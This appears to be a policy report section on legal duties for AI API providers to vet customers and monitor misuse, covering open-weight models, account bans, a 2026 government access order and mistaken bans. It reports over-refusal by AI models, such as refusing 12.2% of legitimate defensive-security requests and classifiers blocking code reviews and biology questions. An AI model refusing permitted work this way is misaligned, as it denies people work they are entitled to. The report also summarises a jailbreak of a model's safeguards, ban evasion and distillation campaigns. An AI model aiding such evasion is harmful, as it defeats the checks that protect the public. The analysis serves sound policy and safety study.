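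Open models are also cheaper for attackers. AISI calculated that one long simulated attack cost about $85 with either of two Claude models, $46 with Z.ai's GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4-Pro. DeepSeek's model did not get as far into the network, but an attacker with many possible targets may accept a lower success rate at that price. Some attackers would therefore choose an open model even if no provider banned them.

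### Open models on somebody else's computers

People who use an open-weight model often rent it from a company that runs it. *Are Open Models Catching Up?* (Cloutier, Kan and colleagues, 2026) reports that one such company, Fireworks, processes more than 40 trillion tokens a day. That is twice what OpenAI's API handled at the end of March. These hosts count as API providers here, and they can check customers and watch for misuse much as OpenAI does.

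A law that covered only the developers of closed models would leave out open-weight models, and a banned customer could switch to one in minutes. Officials have so far focused mainly on closed models. The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t* reports that a voluntary White House scheme for reviewing models' cyber risks apparently does not cover open ones.

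Duties on hosts would work best for the largest open models, which need more computing power than most people own. A model that can write scam texts may run on a laptop, without a host. An attacker can also rent servers and install a large model on them, or use a host in a country without such duties. Both take more skill or effort than opening an API account, so the duties would probably stop more amateurs than professionals.

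Customer checks might also slow the development of open models. Anthropic says the Chinese laboratories' progress depends "in significant part" on abilities taken from American models. If that is right, keeping those laboratories out would widen the gap between their models and American ones, and lengthen the period in which other duties can work. But Anthropic has a commercial interest in this argument, and nobody outside the laboratories can easily tell how much the copying contributed.

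### What happened after providers stepped in

Providers have ended some serious operations, though usually after the attackers had already claimed victims. The clearest case is the 2025 hacking campaign that Anthropic attributed to a Chinese state-sponsored group. According to ISACA's *AI-driven ransomware fuels rise in new cyberthreat groups*, AI agents did 80–90% of the work in each operation, and people stepped in at only four to six decision points. The group had tried to break into about 30 organisations and succeeded with a few before Anthropic shut it out. Earlier that year, Anthropic had banned a criminal who used Claude to steal data from at least 17 organisations and demand ransoms.

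These bans probably prevented some further attacks, because a group that relies on one model for most of its work should find it hard to continue without it. Such bans may be less effective now. In 2025 the attackers would have had to rebuild their system around a noticeably weaker open model, but the open models of late 2026 are considerably better at hacking.

The distillation campaigns show how quickly a customer can adapt. Anthropic discovered MiniMax's campaign while it was still running, before MiniMax had released the model it was training. That was early compared with the other cases, but the campaign still involved over 13 million exchanges. When Anthropic released a new version of Claude during the campaign, MiniMax switched nearly half its requests to the new version within 24 hours.

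The Tumbler Ridge attacker returned after a ban, even though OpenAI had a system for recognising banned users. A legal duty to keep banned users out would give a provider more reason to improve such a system, but it would not make a determined person much easier to recognise.

After most published bans, outsiders can't tell what the user did next, and often the provider can't either. Mishcon de Reya's *Anthropic's first year of AI threat intelligence rewrites the attacker risk model* points out that Anthropic sees only misuse of its own models, and that skilled attackers may choose open models or other providers to avoid its monitoring. The law firm also notes that misuse to improve phishing emails fell by 8.6% in Anthropic's data. It takes this as a sign that attackers have moved on to more serious uses, but they may equally well have moved their phishing to another model.

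AI misuse has also grown while providers were banning users. In the last quarter of 2025, Google Threat Intelligence Group saw attackers increasingly use AI to research targets, deceive people and write malware. As with robocalls, we don't know how much faster misuse would have grown without the bans.

A regulator could get better evidence by requiring providers to report how many banned customers they later found again, and how long that took. If several providers compared records under privacy safeguards, they could also count people who had moved from one provider to another. These records would still miss anyone who moved to a private copy of an open model, but they would show whether a ban delayed users by a few minutes or by months.

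### Can a provider tell what a request is for?

Even a provider with no competitors would have trouble recognising some misuse. The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor make this argument in *AI safety is not a model property*, published in AI Snake Oil. The text of a phishing email is usually ordinary, such as a message about an urgent deadline. The harmful part is the linked page or the attachment, which the model never sees. A provider could be sure of blocking phishing emails only if its model refused to write any emails at all.

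Narayanan and Kapoor find that other kinds of misuse are also hard to recognise from the request alone. Most questions someone would ask while making a biological weapon are general questions about biology. A propagandist can ask for accurate summaries of real news stories and add the misleading context afterwards. They conclude that the main defences against misuse belong downstream, where attackers use what the model has produced. Against phishing, for instance, they recommend the email scanners and lists of dangerous websites that already exist.

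*AI safety is sometimes a model property*, a short reply, argues against ruling out safeguards at any one level in general. Some safeguards work best in the model, while others work best in the system around it or in the place where people use it, so each case needs its own judgement.

An API provider also has more evidence of misuse than the model does, because it can compare thousands of requests while the model processes only one. For example, Anthropic says the laboratories behind the distillation campaigns used prompts like one instructing Claude to act as an expert data analyst and explain its reasoning. Anyone might send that prompt once, but tens of thousands of variations from hundreds of coordinated accounts are much harder to explain innocently.

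Several weak warning signs can be more useful than one careful reading. Suppose one customer in 1,000 is a scammer, and each sign, such as a payment card shared by many new accounts, is ten times as common among scammers as among other customers. The chance that a customer is a scammer is then about 1% with one sign, 9% with two, 50% with three and 91% with four. These figures are invented and assume that the signs are independent, which they rarely are, so a real provider would need more signs to reach the same certainty.

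Narayanan and Kapoor say that reviewing a whole account after the fact is technically far easier than building safety into a model, because an account may contain hundreds of requests, and an attack that has already happened can be evidence of what the user intended. They also suggest requiring anyone who hosts a model, open or closed, to meet standards for monitoring and reporting misuse. Their argument therefore counts heavily against a duty to refuse every harmful request, but only slightly against duties to monitor accounts and act on any misuse found.

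Patterns only appear across repeated requests, however. A scammer who asks for one letter leaves almost nothing to compare, and a reseller that mixes thousands of people's requests can hide a pattern. The downstream defences matter more in those cases, though Narayanan and Kapoor acknowledge that everybody else has to pay for them.

### Fraud, intrusion, weapons and sexual imagery

Duties on API providers would probably reduce ordinary fraud least. A scammer needs little from a model, can get it from an open one, and sends requests that look like a bank's. Phone networks, email services and the banks that send victims' money are still best placed to stop this fraud. Providers could help stop larger operations, such as an application that holds thousands of personalised conversations with victims. The application makes enough requests for a provider to spot the pattern, and if the provider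 cuts it off, its owner may lose a good deal of money while moving it to another model. A duty to act on notice would also help someone whose voice a scammer had cloned on a commercial service, though it would only cover that service.

Intrusion is easier for API providers to detect, because an AI agent that attacks a network may process tens of millions of tokens and its requests follow recognisable steps, such as searching for weak machines and then trying stolen passwords. Narayanan and Kapoor cited research that found open models added little risk in finding software vulnerabilities, but the recent tests of GLM and Kimi make that conclusion hard to apply today. Criminals who use simple attacks on badly maintained systems already have adequate substitutes, but a duty could deny those attacking well-defended systems the best models for perhaps half a year after each advance. That delay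 is worthwhile only if the defenders use it to repair their systems.

With weapons, even a delay or a small reduction in risk could be valuable, because one successful attack might kill a great many people. Vetting is also more practical, since relatively few customers need detailed help with dangerous biology and most of them work for institutions that can confirm it. But we know less about the alternatives. AISI warns that its estimates of how far open models trail the frontier apply only to hacking, so the gap in biology might be smaller or larger. Published bans mostly concern other kinds of misuse, so they offer little guidance. As Narayanan and Kapoor argue, an attacker also needs materials and laboratory skill, so checks by the companies that make genetic material would still matter if a model gave dangerous advice.

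The argument about context mostly doesn't apply to sexual images of children, because they are harmful whatever the user plans to do with them. A provider can reasonably block them every time and report the account. Images of adults are harder, because a model can't detect whether the person shown has consented. Many developers block all nude images, which Narayanan and Kapoor consider a worthwhile tradeoff, unlike refusing to write emails. Open models can already make both kinds of image, so no duty on providers would stop a determined offender. But a teenager who wants a fake nude picture of a classmate is more likely to use a website than to install a model. Cutting off the companies behind such websites could therefore prevent many of these images, provided the duty also covered companies that host open models.

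## What would such duties cost legitimate users?

Any check that keeps wrongdoers away from a model will also stop or delay some honest customers, much as call-blocking software mislabels some calls from clinics and schools. Kraakman and Hamdani both saw this harm as a reason to be cautious about gatekeeper liability. In an extreme case in June 2026, Anthropic could comply with a US government order banning some users only by cutting off every user.

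### The June 2026 access order

On June 9, 2026, Anthropic released two versions of the same model. Claude Fable 5 had strong safeguards and was for general use. Claude Mythos 5 had fewer safeguards, and only selected organisations could use it, for defensive security work.

Researchers at Amazon then found a way around some of Fable's safeguards. According to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), they got the model to identify software vulnerabilities and, in one case, to write code showing how to exploit one. The government learned of their report. On June 12, according to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), the company received an order that barred all foreign nationals, inside or outside the United States, from using either model, including Anthropic's own foreign staff.

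The order took effect immediately. Anthropic had no reliable way to check nationality in real time, so it disabled both models for everyone and left its older ones running.

Anthropic disputed the danger, saying that every model it tested, including its much weaker Haiku 4.5, could write the same exploit code. Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026) reported the administration's view that the company had failed to respond seriously to Amazon's concerns. Anthropic's tests were specific, but the company was judging its own product.

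Customers objected within two days. Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic’s AI Model Suspension Vexes Its Cyber, Tech Customers* (2026) describes a letter in which more than a hundred technology and security executives asked the government to lift the ban, writing that it had "taken the best models away from defenders". Camille Stewart Gloster, a former White House cybersecurity official, said companies had been using Mythos to find weaknesses before attackers could fully use such models. She warned that blunt restrictions can also split teams that include foreign staff and push people towards less transparent workarounds. These are the views of customers and advisers, and they do not measure how the interruption affected users.

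Around June 18, some outlets falsely reported that Fable was back, in some versions with nationality checks. Tech Jacks Solutions (2026), which had repeated the claim, withdrew it on June 22.

Access returned in stages. On June 26, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick allowed a list of organisations, their foreign employees and Anthropic's foreign employees to use Mythos without an export licence. The list covered more than 100 US companies and institutions, according to *US allows partial release of Anthropic's Mythos AI model* (Fatimah, 2026). Lutnick kept the right to change the list "at any time". The department lifted the controls on both models on June 30, and Fable returned the next day.

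*US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models* (Sobhan, 2026) reports the terms in Lutnick's letter. Anthropic agreed to look for and address security risks, to work with the government on protocols for these and future models, and to report malicious activity. Lutnick's department could bring the controls back if Anthropic broke its commitments or circumstances changed. This duty to report misuse applied only to Anthropic, and no legislature had debated it.

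Legitimate users still faced disruption after Fable returned. Anthropic had trained a new classifier that blocked Amazon's technique in over 99% of cases, but it also flagged harmless requests more often during routine coding.

### A lawsuit without a ruling

The Commerce Department's legal authority was uncertain. Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) explains that the department relied on its powers over emerging technologies and over items that might reach foreign military intelligence services. But the department had never treated access to a model through an API as an export. Its export bureau had said in opinions from 2009, 2011 and 2014 that using cloud software remotely is not an export if no technology or source code is transferred. A bill pending in Congress would give the bureau power over remote access, which suggests that it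 lacked that power in June.

Legion LegalTech, a US company with employees in Canada, sued the government on June 23 (The Next Web, 2026). It argued that it had a contractual right to use Fable and that the order exceeded the export-control statutes (MLex, *Anthropic customer Legion LegalTech sues US to undo Fable 5*, 2026). Legion dropped the case once access returned. In Spencer Fane's *Diana Lyn Curtis Shutzer Comments on AI Export Controls in Law360* (2026), Legion's lawyer said the real question was whether an agency can shut off commercial AI "without warning, without evidence, and without process". No court answered that question, so another provider could receive a similar order.

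### What a nationality rule requires

When a provider can't tell which users a rule covers, it has to apply the rule to everyone. Ordinary customer checks would have shown Anthropic that Legion was an American business, but the order also covered Legion's Canadian staff. Anthropic would have needed to know the nationality of all its customers' employees who used the model, and of everyone whose requests reached it through someone else's application. Greenberg Traurig's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* (2026) advised customers to work out which employees, contractors and automated tools could reach the two models, even indirectly, a task that might take a large company weeks.

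However, the case is a poor guide to how a normal misuse duty would affect legitimate users. The order applied to people because of who they were rather than what they had done, and it gave Anthropic no time to prepare. The TRACED Act gave phone companies about 18 months to adopt caller authentication, and a carrier that ignores an FCC notice has at least 28 days before other carriers must refuse its calls. With that much time, Anthropic could have collected documents first and kept most customers connected.

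### Ninety-nine innocent accounts in every hundred

A provider with plenty of time to prepare would still flag many honest customers. Suppose it has a million accounts, one in 10,000 of which belongs to an attacker, and its screening catches 99% of attackers but wrongly flags 1% of everyone else. It would flag 99 attackers and 9,999 honest customers, so about 99% of the flagged accounts would belong to honest customers. Even if it wrongly flagged only 0.1% of honest customers, it would still flag about ten of them for each attacker it caught.

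Closing every flagged account would shut out nearly 10,000 honest people, while ignoring the flags would leave 99 attackers free to continue. Instead, the provider could switch off only its hacking features for those accounts and ask the customers for evidence of their work. If 95% of the honest customers and 10% of the attackers provided satisfactory evidence, about 500 honest customers and 89 attackers would remain restricted. Staff could review those cases individually, and appeals could correct some of the remaining mistakes.

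These invented figures fit rare, serious misuse. Where misuse is common, as among fake accounts registered in bulk, most flags may be correct.

The best real figures on mistaken bans come from Anthropic's *System Trust and Reporting* (2026) for the first half of 2026 and, for the half-year before, from No AI Lockout, a campaign by locked-out users that reproduces the company's data:

| | July–December 2025 | January–June 2026 |
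|---|---|---|
| Accounts banned | 1.45 million | 11.4 million |
| Appeals | 52,000 | 398,000 |
| Bans overturned | 1,700 | 42,000 |
| Share of appeals that succeeded | 3.3% | 10.6% |

Bans rose nearly eightfold, and the success rate of appeals tripled. Anthropic may have become less accurate as it banned more accounts, or its reviewers may have become more willing to admit mistakes. The 10.6% success rate covers only bans that were appealed. Applying it to all 11.4 million bans would mean about 1.2 million were wrong, which is probably too high because innocent people have more reason to appeal. Counting only the 42,000 bans overturned on appeal probably gives too low a figure, since some innocent people don't bother to appeal. The figures don't separate API customers from people who use the chatbot.

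To appeal, a customer logs in with the banned account and fills in a form. Anthropic promises to reply as soon as it can but sets no deadline. No AI Lockout, a campaign site, complains that ordinary users often have only "a form and silence", though it can't show how common that is. Without a deadline, a business built on the API could lose its customers in a week, even if it later wins its appeal.

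### Harmless questions that look dangerous

Providers also refuse individual requests from people whose accounts remain open. *Defensive Refusal Bias* (Campbell, Kale and colleagues, 2026) tested three models from 2024 on 2,390 requests that students wrote while defending live computer systems in an official competition. Every request was legitimate, but the models refused 12.2% of them. They refused 34.3% of requests to analyse malware and 43.8% of requests to make a system harder to attack.

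The models refused 21.8% of requests in which students said they had permission, and 11.6% of the others. When the researchers removed the claim from those requests but kept the tasks the same, the refusal rate fell to 13.7%. The exact rates are out of date, and they count vague answers as refusals. But the pattern makes sense, because attackers also say they have permission, and a model can't check whether they do.

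Newer models have the same problem, partly by design. Anthropic set Fable's classifiers to block many requests that were probably harmless so that fewer harmful ones would get through. TechCrunch's *Cybersecurity researchers aren’t happy about the guardrails on Anthropic’s Fable* (2026) quotes one user's complaint that "even asking for a code review" triggered the classifiers. Another researcher, Suiche, thought it better to start too strict and relax the limits later.

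*Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026) reports that Anthropic launched Fable with a filter that blocked almost all biology questions and sent them to a weaker model. An August update cut these diversions by about 85%, so people could ask Fable about their lab results. Anthropic says the new filter still generally catches dangerous requests. If so, Anthropic could have avoided most of the original blocking with two more months of work. The filter still blocked requests for help with virology, toxicology and molecular design, which made Fable unusable for professional drug research.

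No statute required any of this, and a duty with large penalties could make providers even more cautious. Suppose a provider earns one cent for answering a doubtful request, and one such answer in a million leads to an attack for which the provider would owe $100,000. The expected penalty is ten cents per answer, so the provider would do better to refuse all million requests.

Identity checks can also help legitimate users. Anthropic blocks Fable users from penetration testing, in which a company hires someone to try to break into its systems. It says this work differs from a crime only in who does it and with what authorisation, and that it will keep blocking such requests until it can limit them to "known good actors". A security researcher may therefore gain more from showing an ID than from staying anonymous.

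### Keeping requests and passports

Monitoring reduces users' privacy because some attacks can be detected only by looking at several requests together. In Axios' *OpenAI previews zero-retention safety system as Anthropic requires data logs* (2026), OpenAI's Aleah Houze gives the example of someone who asks about a weakness in a company's software, then asks in a later conversation what security tools can detect.

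From June 9, Anthropic kept requests to its most capable models for 30 days, even for customers who previously had zero-retention arrangements. CX Today's *Anthropic Drops Data Retention Requirement for Mythos and Fable 5.1* reports that this prevented banks, healthcare providers and law firms from adopting the models.

Anthropic's answer, described in *Developing Enterprise Frontier Safeguards with our customers*, is to let customers store the logs in their own cloud accounts under their own encryption keys. Anthropic's automated systems look for patterns and send any warnings to the customer's staff. This should suit a bank that fears a stolen access key, but it would work badly with a reseller that profits from criminals, because the reseller would receive the warnings about its own business. A law could permit the arrangement for well-vetted customers, but requiring providers to hold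 all requests themselves would rule it out.

Leaks of identity data are harder to remedy, since a victim can't change a face or fingerprint. Security Affairs' *88 ID Verification Breaches Show the Cost of Collecting Identity Data* reports that 41 of 88 breaches leaked ID scans, selfies or biometric data. The list covers only breaches, so it doesn't show how often such systems fail. It includes Persona, which checks IDs for Anthropic, although that incident exposed the configuration of Persona's own web pages.

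Appeals can also expose users' identity documents. The Record reports that hackers may have obtained ID photos of about 70,000 users of the messaging platform Discord. A contractor had used the photos to review appeals about users' ages.

The longer a provider keeps users' documents, the more a thief can take. In a later Discord trial with Persona, the information could be stored for up to seven days, according to Fortune (2026). If a provider checked 10,000 people a week, a thief would find about 10,000 sets of documents with a seven-day limit, but more than two million if the provider kept them for at least four years, as the FCC proposes for phone companies.

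Leaked documents also weaken identity checks. Krebs on Security (2026) describes a criminal service that sells driver's licence images and claims to get them from an ongoing breach at "a major identity verification company". Its stock grew by almost 400,000 records in one day. If the claim is true, criminals can buy documents collected for one identity check and use them to pass another.

*One Million Passports Leaked Online* (Schneier, 2026) describes the leak of almost a million passports that people had shown to buy cannabis. Schneier points out that a weakly protected system with a trivial purpose put a valuable document at risk. An AI provider that demanded a passport before drafting an ordinary email would make the same mistake.

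### People and companies shut out

Some honest people can't pass the checks because they have no physical photo ID. Neither Anthropic nor OpenAI appears to publish how many people fail for this reason, so outsiders can't compare the number of honest people excluded with the amount of misuse the checks prevent.

Location restrictions can also exclude people who have done nothing harmful. Anthropic may ban an account because it was created in an unsupported country, and its published total of bans doesn't show how many were for this reason. The three Chinese laboratories that copied Claude's abilities got around the same restriction with thousands of false accounts, so the rule most affects people who won't lie about where they are. Foreign customers in supported countries face a different risk, that the United States could cut off their access. After the June order, some European lawmakers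 called this an American "kill switch".

Compliance costs weigh more on small companies. If staff, audits and secure storage cost $300,000 a year (an invented figure), that is 0.03% of revenue for a provider with sales of $1 billion but 15% for a reseller with sales of $2 million. The reseller may close or sell to a larger rival, which would leave its customers with fewer other providers to turn to after a mistaken ban.

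Large customers can also negotiate. Anthropic designed its new storage arrangement with more than 100 of them, including every US bank that regulators class as globally important. Help Net Security's *Anthropic’s Enterprise Frontier Safeguards lets your Claude logs stay in your cloud* calls them "a self-selected group of large buyers". Anthropic doesn't charge for the service, but customers pay for the cloud storage and need staff to review the warnings. A three-person company with confidential data may have neither the staff to do this nor the influence to negotiate a simpler arrangement.

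### What the remedies give up

Each of the main proposals for protecting honest users makes some misuse easier or moves a cost to somebody else.

| Remedy | Who it helps | What it gives up |
|---|---|---|
| Volume thresholds | Students, hobbyists and small developers, who avoid the checks | Control over misuse that needs few requests or many small accounts |
| Graded checks | Most customers, and specialists who can prove their role | Anonymity for honest people in sensitive fields |
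| Notice and appeal | Customers the provider wrongly flagged | Staff time, and some secrecy about detection |
| Safe harbours | Providers that take the required precautions | Compensation for some victims |

Applying the duties only above a set volume of use is the cheapest way to protect small developers, and it keeps millions of people's passport details out of databases. However, it doesn't suit models with dangerous capabilities.

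With graded checks, providers ask for more information only when a customer wants a sensitive capability, as OpenAI and Anthropic already do for some security and biology work. A researcher without an employer may struggle to qualify, so a fair scheme would accept other evidence, such as published work, although this would also give impostors more ways to qualify.

Notice and appeal need a deadline to be useful to a business. Reviewing Anthropic's 398,000 appeals at ten minutes each would take about 65 full-time reviewers six months, which a company of its size can afford. A warning before closure would let an honest customer correct a mistake, but it would also give an attacker time to finish the attack. Providers could suspend an account immediately during an apparent attack and give notice first in other cases. They could also tell a customer which rule it seems to have broken without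 revealing which signal led them to suspect it.

The effect of a safe harbour depends on which mistakes it covers. The FCC protects carriers that block some lawful calls by accident, which makes blocking the safer choice. The same protection for API providers would encourage them to refuse more people. Protecting providers that made reasonable checks but still admitted a criminal would encourage them to accept more customers they had doubts about, but the criminal's victims might get no compensation. A legislature could offer both protections and limit the one for mistaken blocking to providers that offer a prompt appeal.

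Governments could also match their orders to the severity of the flaw. After the June dispute, Anthropic and its partners began drafting a five-level severity scale for jailbreaks, which are techniques for getting around a model's safeguards. A technique gets the lowest rating if it gives attackers nothing beyond what existing tools offer. By Anthropic's account, Amazon's finding would rate at or near the bottom. At that level, an order to fix the flaw within a few days might have been enough. But Anthropic both ran the tests and wrote the first draft of the scale. If its assessment had been wrong, attackers could have used the technique while officials were still rating it.
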